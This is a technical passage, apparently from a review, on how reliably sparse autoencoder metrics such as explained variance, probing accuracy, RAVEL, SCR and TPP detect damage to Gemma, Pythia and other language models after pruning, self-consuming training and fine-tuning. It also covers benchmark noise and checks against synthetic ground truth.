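Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and applied the existing autoencoders unchanged. They evaluated all 26 layers with SAEBench's reconstruction, functional, absorption, SCR and TPP tests. They left out sparse probing, although they argue that their tests together cover every relevant way an SAE can fail. The table gives averages for the middle layers, 9 to 17.

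| | Unpruned | Magnitude | WANDA | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation energy | | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| KL score | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| SCR | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| TPP | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered explained variance by 11%, SCR by 57% and TPP by 79%, but it lowered the KL score by less than 3%. Someone who checked only the KL score would have concluded that the SAE still worked about as well as before.

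The KL score evidently compares the pruned model's predictions with and without the SAE, so it doesn't measure the damage from pruning. After WANDA pruning, Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 212, which corresponds to choosing at random among 212 tokens, but its KL score in the middle layers matched the unpruned model's to three decimal places.

Perturbation energy separates magnitude pruning from the other two methods but does not rank those two correctly. SparseGPT had lower energy in the early, middle and late layers, but WANDA kept higher explained variance in all three. The paper's results contain exceptions to its claim that magnitude pruning did the most damage on every metric and in every layer. At layer 22, for example, magnitude pruning raised SCR from 0.404 to 0.442, while the other methods lowered it.

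Gupte and colleagues also conclude that middle layers are the most vulnerable. The clearest evidence is SCR, which magnitude pruning lowered by 57% in the middle layers and 18% in the late layers. But explained variance fell slightly more in the late layers, from 0.868 to 0.754, as did TPP in relative terms. The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy of the three groups, and the researchers attribute their vulnerability to damage accumulating from earlier layers. If they are right, a single layer's perturbation energy is a poor measure of how far its residual stream has moved.

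The metrics also diverged in other models. In Pythia-70M, magnitude pruning cut average explained variance from 0.948 to 0.559 but TPP only from 0.051 to 0.042. In Mistral-7B, explained variance fell only from 0.984 to 0.979, while TPP fell from 0.050 to 0.021. SCR and TPP are noisy enough that small differences mean little. But in relative terms, explained variance fell much more than TPP in Pythia-70M and much less in Mistral-7B, so no single measure of the size of the shift could predict all the metrics.

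SAEBench's standard procedure trains new classifiers and selects latents again for each model. SCR and TPP therefore presumably measured whether suitable latents could still be found, not whether the latents chosen on the unpruned model still worked.

### Sparse probing on a pruned model

In the earlier compression study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) included sparse probing. They pruned Gemma-2-2B to 50% sparsity with WANDA and compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 12 of the pruned model: the original SAE unchanged, the original SAE with 25% or 50% of its own weights pruned, and a new SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model. They tested each kind on the residual stream and on the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They refitted the probes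 for each SAE.

The RAVEL column averages the paper's scores for six pairs of entity and attribute, such as a city and its country.

| Activations | SAE | Explained variance | KL score | RAVEL | Probe, $k=1$ | Probe, $k=5$ | Full-latent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Original | 0.867 | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.954 |
| Residual stream | Pruned 25% | 0.867 | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.768 | 0.871 | 0.955 |
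| Residual stream | Pruned 50% | 0.828 | 0.981 | 0.68 | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.956 |
| Residual stream | Newly trained | 0.883 | 0.978 | 0.67 | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.956 |
| MLP output | Pruned 25% | 0.633 | 0.714 | 0.57 | 0.712 | 0.835 | 0.943 |
| MLP output | Pruned 50% | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.49 | 0.703 | 0.822 | 0.937 |
| MLP output | Newly trained | 0.750 | 0.502 | 0.36 | 0.712 | 0.829 | 0.942 |

The MLP results show how insensitive the probe can be. Pruning 50% of the SAE's weights instead of 25% lowered explained variance and RAVEL by about 15% each, but one-latent accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The newly trained SAE had the same one-latent accuracy as the SAE pruned by 25%, but a RAVEL score of 0.36 instead of 0.57. Full-latent accuracy stayed between 0.937 and 0.943 throughout.

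The KL score magnifies small differences, because deleting the MLP output entirely changed the model's predictions by only 0.053 nats of KL divergence. With the three autoencoders in place, the divergences were 0.015, 0.021 and 0.026 nats, so the drop in the score was less serious than it looks. The fall in the RAVEL score is better evidence of a practical problem, because it means changing latents was less likely to change the intended fact without changing others.

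The table omits the original SAE on the MLP output because its results don't seem comparable with the rest. The model's loss without any SAE should be the same in every column, but it is 5.056 nats in this SAE's column and 3.125 in the others, which suggests a different model or different data. This SAE's reported one-latent accuracy is 0.661, which, taken at face value, would mean that deleting a quarter of its weights improved the probe's accuracy by five percentage points.

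Gupte and colleagues conclude that the original SAE and its lightly pruned version can replace one trained on the pruned model. But the newly trained SAEs were weak baselines because they were not sparse. On the residual stream, the new SAE averaged 4,659 active latents per token, compared with 82 for the original. This density probably accounts for its high explained variance, and it makes the code nearly useless to a human reader. The one-latent probe still reached 0.748. A k-sparse probe limits how many latents the classifier can use, but not how many are active.

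Every SAE in the comparison ran on the pruned model, so the study gives evidence about which SAE to use after pruning but does not show how much pruning itself changed probing accuracy. On the residual stream, all four choices gave similar probing accuracy. Their differences at $k=1$ are smaller than 0.035, the difference needed to reliably distinguish two single runs of this test.

### Five generations of synthetic text

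Further training can change a model more gradually than pruning. Developers increasingly train models on web text that other models wrote. Doing this repeatedly can narrow the range of text a model produces, which is called model collapse. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how model collapse affects an SAE in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

They started with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each of five generations, they sampled about 5.1 million tokens from the current model and trained it on them. They also gave a control model the same amount of training on real text, because any further training changes the activations, even on good data. They report most results as damage, meaning how much worse a metric is for the model trained on its own output than for the control at the same generation.

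By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. At each generation, the researchers evaluated the original SAE unchanged and then a version fine-tuned on the new activations. For Pythia, they tested BatchTopK autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, plus a JumpReLU and a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,000. They used SAEBench's probing test and refitted every probe.

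With the old SAE on Pythia, explained variance fell further behind the control in every generation, for every size and architecture. The widest SAE fell furthest behind. Probes that used all the latents barely changed in accuracy, but probes that used only a few got worse, and the one-latent probe declined most. Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the reconstruction gap but did not remove the gap in few-latent probing.

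| Pythia-160M, compared with the control | Original SAE | Fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | increasingly worse | mostly restored |
| Full-latent probe | little or no damage | little or no damage |
| One-latent probe | increasingly worse | still worse |

With the original SAE, probe accuracy stays high even though reconstruction fails, as long as the probe can use every latent. Fine-tuning the SAE restores reconstruction but not the accuracy of a probe limited to a few latents. In the earlier decomposition, the damage was in $A_{\text{full}} - A_1$, the difference in accuracy between probing the whole code and probing one latent.

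The paper plots the probe results without printing their values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The full-latent probe is also an easy test. Yin and colleagues measured accuracies near 94% with it on the same model, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can often make up for a damaged latent by using others that carry similar information. If this probe's accuracy drops only slightly, the labels are still easy to predict, but the concept may have become weaker in many individual latents.

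Results for Gemma were mixed. The old SAE's reconstruction hardly changed at layer 5, but got moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of this. Probe accuracy with few latents fell most consistently at layer 12, and fine-tuning recovered much of the loss. At layer 19, where reconstruction had changed most, probe accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. SCR and TPP showed no consistent pattern in either model.

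Gemma may simply have changed less, because the researchers trained it at low numerical precision, which can round small weight updates to zero. They caution against comparing the size of the effects between the two models. They also trained each lineage only once, so their error bars cover variation between runs of SAE fine-tuning but not between runs of the five generations. Another Pythia lineage might lose more or less localisation.

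### Why reconstruction returns more easily than localisation

Gupte and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear autoencoder that has no sparsity constraint. With $r$ latents, it reconstructs best by keeping the $r$ directions in which the activations vary most. These directions may move when the model changes, and the old autoencoder then misses variance along the new ones.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with variances of 5 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps one direction. The best direction explains $5/6 \approx 83\%$ of the variance. If further training of the model turns the main direction by 30°, the old autoencoder captures only $5\cos^2 30° + \sin^2 30° = 4$ of the 6 units of variance, or 67%. Fine-tuning the autoencoder can turn its direction by the same 30° and restore the 83%, because the activations are no harder to reconstruct than before.

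If variance grew uniformly, the best directions for a linear autoencoder would stay the same, so it would not become out of date in this way. A thresholded code could still become less sparse. For example, a normally distributed latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that fires above 2 fires on 2.3% of tokens. If the standard deviation grows to 1.2, it fires on 4.8%.

Reconstruction fixes which directions the autoencoder keeps as a group, but not how it divides them into latents. Let the columns of $W$ now be $r$ perpendicular decoder directions of length one, so that $z = W^{\top}x$ is the code and $WW^{\top}x$ the reconstruction. Choose any rotation $Q$, a square matrix with $QQ^{\top} = I$, and use $W' = WQ$ instead. The reconstruction is the same for every activation, because

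$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}.$$

The latents become $z' = Q^{\top}z$. A full-latent probe loses nothing either, since for any weights $a$,

$$a^{\top}z = a^{\top}QQ^{\top}z = (Q^{\top}a)^{\top}z'.$$

A probe with weights $Q^{\top}a$ on the new latents therefore gives every text the same score as before, but this isn't guaranteed if the probe can use only a few latents.

An example with 16 latents shows how much it can lose. Latent 1 equals $2y$ plus noise, the same signal as along $u$ in the earlier illustration, and the other 15 latents contain only noise. All the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance 1, so a probe on latent 1 is again 97.7% accurate. A rotation can spread latent 1 evenly across 16 new latents, with a weight of $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ in each. Each new latent then equals $\tfrac12 y$ or $-\tfrac12 y$ plus noise that still has variance 1.

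A probe that reads $k$ of them can flip the signs where necessary and add them up. The signal in the sum is $\tfrac{k}{2}y$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$. The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k/2}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right).$$

| Latents read | Accuracy before rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
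| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The reconstruction error is identical in the two columns. Neither explained variance nor a full-latent probe could detect the difference.

These figures are for refitted probes. A fixed probe that kept reading latent 1 would fall to 69.1%, or to 30.9% if the signal there had changed sign. A fixed full-latent probe would do no better, because all its weight was on latent 1. None of the three Gupte studies reports a probe fitted before the change and kept, so they do not show how well an existing monitor would work afterward.

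The rotation argument proves that reconstruction can recover without localisation, but not that a rotation caused the result in Pythia, as Gupte and colleagues acknowledge. Sparse training discourages such a free rotation. If one latent with a value of 4 becomes 16 latents with values of 1, the squared length stays at 16 but the $L_1$ penalty rises from 4 to 16, and a BatchTopK autoencoder needs 16 active latents instead of one. If a concept instead split into several narrower latents, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes, the penalty and the number of active latents would rise much less. The split would still lower one-latent accuracy without harming reconstruction or the full-latent probe.

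One-latent probes had already got worse with the original SAE, before fine-tuning could have rearranged its latents, so the initial cause must be a change in the model's activations. Perhaps the concept's direction turned away from the encoder direction that used to match it. Fine-tuning then put little pressure on the SAE to restore the match, because its loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction and doesn't use concept labels. The probe's ranking of latents also depends on their scale, so part of the drop in accuracy could have come from the model's changes making a less informative latent larger.

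Training new autoencoders from scratch on the fifth-generation models would help separate these explanations. If one-latent probes worked well on a new SAE, the fine-tuned one had probably stayed too close to its old latents. If they did just as badly, the model probably represents the concepts in a way that sparse autoencoders no longer isolate. Gupte and colleagues only fine-tuned, because they wanted to know whether an existing SAE remains usable.

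### Chat models, quantization and transfer between models

An SAE trained on a base model often still works after the model is trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The paper compared an SAE trained on the base model with one trained on the instruction-tuned model, running both on the instruction-tuned model. The two SAEs had nearly identical explained variance and change in loss at five of the six depths tested, and differed clearly only at the deepest layer. The comparison did not include a probe, so it doesn't show whether particular concepts stayed in the same latents.

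*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took base-model autoencoders for Gemma at layers 12 to 16 and fine-tuned copies on chat data. The original and fine-tuned versions gave similar overall losses, but the fine-tuned version better reconstructed the refusal direction, which is associated with the model declining a request. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true direction, compared with 0.86 for the original.

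The researchers consider this difference slight, and for their purposes it may be. But a cosine similarity of 0.98 puts the reconstruction about 11° from the true direction, while 0.86 puts it about 31° away. The component perpendicular to the true direction makes up 4% of the reconstruction's squared length in the first case and 26% in the second. Because this test compared a direction with its own reconstruction, without refitting a classifier, it revealed an error in one concept that the average loss had largely hidden.

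Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The derivation of the pruning bound doesn't rely on pruned weights becoming zero, so the same inequality applies if $\Delta W$ consists of rounding errors, again provided that the SAE has a finite $L$. The bound would limit the reconstruction error but would not guarantee that individual latents are preserved. The title of *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) makes a similar point about perplexity.

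Besides fine-tuning an SAE, researchers can adapt it by transferring its weights from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) learned between the residual streams of models of different sizes. They found that small and large models represent text in highly similar ways.

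The same idea could preserve localisation after a model changes. If the change is close to a rotation of the activations, a map fitted between the new and old activations on the same texts can undo the rotation before the activations reach the encoder, so the old latents keep their meanings. In the 16-latent example, applying the inverse rotation would return the fixed one-latent probe to 97.7% accuracy without refitting it. The map could not restore information that the model had lost, and it would fail if the change were large and nonlinear, but either failure would show up in the accuracy of a fixed probe.

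## How precise the score is and where it saturates

Many of the results so far depend on probing scores that hardly changed. The latents may have worked as well as before, or the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, investigated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He reran the same evaluations on one SAE, compared different SAEs throughout training, and used synthetic data to check scores against known features.

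### Rerunning the same evaluation

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE and the language model stayed the same, so any difference between runs is noise from the evaluation.

| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
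| SAEBench probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies to two SAEs evaluated once each. If one run has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent runs has variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, so Chanin estimates it by $s$, the standard deviation of the five runs. To allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, he uses a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a 95% cutoff of 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is then

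$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For SAEBench probing at $k=1$, this is $3.93 \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$.

Suppose a researcher compresses a model, refits the one-latent probes, and finds that their accuracy on SAEBench has fallen from 0.72 to 0.70. The margin of error is 0.035 either way, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.015 to a fall of 0.055, which would remove a quarter of the probes' advantage over guessing. The same observed drop would be reliable at $k=5$, and on sae-probes at $k=1$ it would be five times the threshold for a reliable difference.

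Averaging several runs also lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. That gives about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (The audit prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, apparently because it dropped a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.) In the example, three runs would lower the threshold to 0.020 and five to 0.013, so five runs should be enough to confirm a drop of 0.02.

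The thresholds depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurement on three other SAEs. The standard deviation of SAEBench probing at $k=1$ was 0.004 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, 0.006 for one on GPT-2 Small and 0.003 for one on Llama-3.1-8B. The corresponding thresholds range from about 0.012 to 0.024. He recommends recalculating the threshold for each SAE when precision matters.

Two tests can give different results even when their scores have little noise. On SAEBench at $k=1$, the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE averages 0.756 and the 65,000-latent one 0.722, a gap too large to be noise in five-run averages. On sae-probes, both average 0.763. Rerunning an evaluation shows how much its score varies on the same datasets, but not how much the result depends on the choice of datasets.

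### Telling autoencoders apart

A researcher comparing two architectures also has to consider that retraining either one would produce a different SAE. Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to see which metrics could separate them.

The first group contained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with one of each type using 50 active latents and the other 100. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated it at 27 checkpoints. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by how much one SAE's score typically fluctuated between checkpoints, after removing the smooth trend. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ from one another only as much as one SAE's score fluctuates.

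The second group contained four Matryoshka variants, which differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three different seeds and split the variance of every metric into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials.

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio, different SAEs | Variant's share, similar SAEs | Seed's share, similar SAEs |
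|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 5.4–6.6 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAEBench probing, $k=1$ | 4.2 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 3.5–3.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 1.1–1.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

(The ranges cover several settings of the same metric.)

SAEBench probing can therefore distinguish a BatchTopK SAE from a Matryoshka SAE, but not close variants from each other. In the second group, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in SAEBench's one-latent score, and a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined exceeded the 0.20 threshold: four reconstruction-related scores, RAVEL's combined score, and sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$. Even for sae-probes, the variant explained only about a quarter of the variance. Some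 of the remaining variance is real improvement during training, which this calculation counts as variation between checkpoints.

The average correlation between different metrics' rankings of the SAEs was also lower when the SAEs were similar, at 0.08 in the second group compared with 0.44 in the first. Even SAEBench probing at $k=1$ and $k=10$ ranked the Matryoshka variants differently, with a correlation of −0.4.

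Mean squared error probably discriminates best because it averages over many activations and needs no labelled texts, selected latents or fitted classifier, each of which can add noise. Training the SAE also directly reduces this error, so it tends to change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next.

Part of squared error's advantage comes from the choice of SAEs, however. An SAE with 100 active latents can normally reconstruct better than one with 50, whether or not its latents are more meaningful. In the second group, squared error ranked the variants in the same order for every seed, from one nested size (best) to four (worst). That order fits the usual pattern, in which nesting makes reconstruction worse. Sae-probes at $k=5$ also consistently ranked one variant first, but it was the variant with two nested sizes.

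### Comparing scores with known features

Chanin used the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to test whether a score reflects quality. Their standard model has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features are much more common than others. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.

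Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Each has only 4,096 latents, because researchers assume that SAEs for real language models have fewer latents than the model has features. The audit assumes that the SAEs mainly learn the 4,096 most common features.

The ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC) measures how closely the SAE's decoder columns match the true directions. An algorithm pairs each column $w_j$ with a different feature direction $d_i$ so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the pairs,

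$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where all the vectors have length one. Because each feature can be used only once, duplicates lower the score. Suppose column A has a similarity of 0.9 to feature 1 and 0.6 to feature 2, while column B has 0.8 and 0.1. Both are closest to feature 1, but the best pairing gives feature 2 to A and feature 1 to B, for an average of 0.7. A decoder of random directions would score roughly 0.15 on the full data, and a perfect one would score 1.

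Chanin then built 92 probing tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. Some combine two or three features with "and" or "or", just as the letter L could be "capital L or lowercase l". As negative controls, he included tasks about the 12,288 rarer features, which the SAEs presumably don't track, so a better SAE should have no advantage on them.

The table shows how closely the ranking of the 35 SAEs by probe accuracy matches their ranking by GT-MCC. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

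| Task | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The probe passes this test fairly well. Every correlation for common or mixed features is clearly positive, and none of the control correlations is. This is good evidence that higher probing accuracy tends to go with better recovery of the true directions among ordinarily trained SAEs.

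The controls worked less well when features fired more often or varied more in strength. In two such versions of the synthetic data, the correlation for single rare features rose to 0.67 and 0.73. These figures come from groups of only nine SAEs, including deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one. Chanin suggests that correlated latents can stand in for a feature the SAE doesn't track, which would let a probe succeed without a matching latent.

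Probing agreed less with a second ground-truth score, GT-F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times. For single common features at $k=16$, the correlation between probing and GT-F1 was −0.22. A latent that often fires weakly when its feature is absent loses precision on GT-F1, but a probe can exclude those weak activations with a higher threshold. So a latent can have a good probing score even if it often fires when its feature is absent.

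The same synthetic data shows that squared error, though precise, doesn't measure feature quality. Of the five architectures Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor GT-MCC and F1. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which made the features interfere more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true features less well. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

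### The ceiling

Probes using 16 latents to predict a single common feature were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across those SAEs. Chanin calls this saturation, meaning the score is so close to its maximum that large differences in quality barely affect it.

The earlier two-class formula, in which accuracy is $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, shows why this happens. If the signal falls from 4 noise standard deviations to 2.5, accuracy goes from 99.997% to 99.4%, a loss of 0.6 percentage points. If it falls by the same proportion from 1.5 to about 0.94, accuracy goes from 93.3% to 82.6%, a loss of almost 11 points.

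The synthetic tasks are easy for a linear classifier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regressions directly on the activations and got an average AUC of 0.9999 for the common features. Sixteen latents evidently retain enough of this information for a probe to reach the ceiling even when none of them closely matches the feature. This would explain why the correlation for single features fell from 0.76 at $k=4$ to 0.49 at $k=16$. For combinations, which are harder to detect with a few latents, the correlation continued to rise.

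Accuracy on the real-text benchmarks is not this close to 100% with one or five latents. The averages may still include some tasks near 100%, such as identifying a language, which would dilute any change in the others. Saturation is a bigger concern for the full-latent probes in the earlier comparisons, where a better SAE had little room to score higher.

The latents can change a lot while the score stays flat. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of activations. Probing accuracy with one latent on SAEBench stayed broadly the same, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher than those trained on 500 million tokens. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million.

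Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much less data is enough to localise concepts. That may be true of the concepts in the test, which are common ones that an SAE could learn early. But the test can miss a difference of 0.035 between single runs, so it is weak evidence that nothing was lost, and most of the latents that changed may be unrelated to its 35 tasks.

### Deliberately damaged autoencoders

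Chanin also damaged a real SAE, the 16,000-latent one from Gemma Scope. He shuffled the decoder in one version, as in the earlier thought experiment, and in another used random weights with a threshold that kept about as many latents active as before. He ran each version three times and used fewer datasets than usual for some tests, so the scores below can be compared with one another but not with those above. Each probe uses five latents.

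| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

As expected, shuffling the decoder destroyed the intervention scores and left both probing scores unchanged. More runs or datasets would not make the probing scores sensitive to the shuffle. Shuffling the decoder columns doesn't change GT-MCC either, because it pairs columns with features without regard to which latent each column belongs to. Probing and GT-MCC correlate well for SAEs whose encoder and decoder were trained together, but that correlation may not hold if the decoder is later damaged.

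The random SAE scored much worse than the original on both probing tests but, like the frozen baselines, still far better than guessing. On SAEBench probing, the gap between random weights and a well-trained SAE is only 0.114, about seven times the smallest reliable difference for this SAE. On sae-probes, the gap is more than twenty times that test's smallest reliable difference, so sae-probes can detect much smaller losses.

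### SCR and TPP

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the quality metrics he audited, apart from the reconstruction scores. He attributes this mainly to its many datasets and its cross-validated penalty. He recommends against using SCR and TPP at all.

The evidence against TPP is strong. With the standard ten latents deleted, the average score on the 65,000-latent SAE is 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.039, so comparing one pair of runs could not reliably detect a drop from that average to zero. On synthetic data, TPP's correlation with GT-MCC was −0.03 for common features, where it should have been high, and 0.42 for rare features, where it should have been near zero.

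SCR at its standard setting did better, with a correlation of 0.65, about the same as one-latent probing. But a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse, possibly because a good SAE represents the unwanted concept with only one or two latents, and deleting hundreds more removes useful information. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data, but each new version had only five trained SAEs, and rankings of five items can easily differ that much by chance.

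Both scores can fall as an SAE trains. With 500 latents deleted, they fell for all four SAEs in the first group. With ten deleted, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin assumes that training makes an SAE better, and so treats these declines as a clear failure of the scores. One could object that training rewards sparse reconstruction rather than separating concepts, so an SAE might actually get somewhat worse at separating them. The synthetic results don't depend on Chanin's assumption.

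Evidence based on SCR and TPP therefore needs to be re-examined. Gupte and colleagues used both metrics, with ten latents deleted, to conclude that pruning damages interventions more than it damages reconstruction. The fall in SCR after magnitude pruning was far too large to be noise, but what the fall means for the SAE's usefulness is less clear. The same uncertainty applies to the decline in TPP that Leask and colleagues saw in larger SAEs.

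The case for Matryoshka SAEs is also weaker, because Karvonen and colleagues counted SCR and TPP among the tests on which these SAEs did best. Their results on the other tests still stand, though the audit did not cover absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide some independent support, since Matryoshka SAEs had the best overall GT-MCC and F1 on their synthetic data despite poor reconstruction. But Korznikov and colleagues ranked them last on data from the same benchmark, so the result may depend on how researchers train the SAEs or count matches.

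Chanin's verdicts also have limits. The comparisons during training all used Gemma-2-2B, with one training seed per SAE in the first group and three in the second, and the second group may not have finished training. The synthetic data assumes that every feature is a fixed direction. It can test the general method of k-sparse probing, but not sae-probes' 113 text datasets, nor RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need a real language model or real text. Chanin acknowledges that a metric could pass all his checks and still be wrong about real language models in ways that nobody can measure without knowing the models' true features.

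## Whether high probe accuracy makes features useful for classification

Probing benchmarks mostly compare one SAE with another. But someone who wants to detect spam or harmful requests can also train an ordinary classifier on the model's raw activations. If that classifier does just as well, a high probing score is no reason to use SAE latents instead.

Latents might still help explain what a classifier relies on, or help researchers find a concept that nobody had thought to label. SAEs have performed worst at prediction, which is also the easiest use to test.

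### Adding SAE probes to the available methods

Encoding adds no information, so latents can help only by making a good classifier easier to find. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights to estimate. If a few latents match the concept, a sparse probe needs only a few weights, so it might need less training data and be less affected by wrong labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks range from simple ones, such as deciding whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another.

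They wanted to know how much a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they trained their five ordinary classifiers, chose the one with the best AUC on validation data, and recorded its AUC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates, with 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three sizes, and chose again in the same way. The gain is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_{\text{all}}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_{\text{base}}),$$

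where $m_{\text{base}}$ is the best ordinary classifier on the validation data and $m_{\text{all}}$ is the best method of either kind. If an ordinary classifier still wins, $\Delta$ is zero. If an SAE probe wins on the validation data but does worse on the test data, $\Delta$ is negative. The researchers call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. This was unsurprising because an ordinary probe works well when data is plentiful, and the researchers then tested harder conditions.

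| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | best method with and without SAE probes | no meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | best method with and without SAE probes | no meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no meaningful average gain at any level |
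| Covariate shift | test texts of a different kind, for 8 tasks | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

The last two conditions make validation data a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared two methods directly. In the other two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but they didn't raise the average. Some of these choices are weak evidence that SAE probes were better, because with very few examples several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE.

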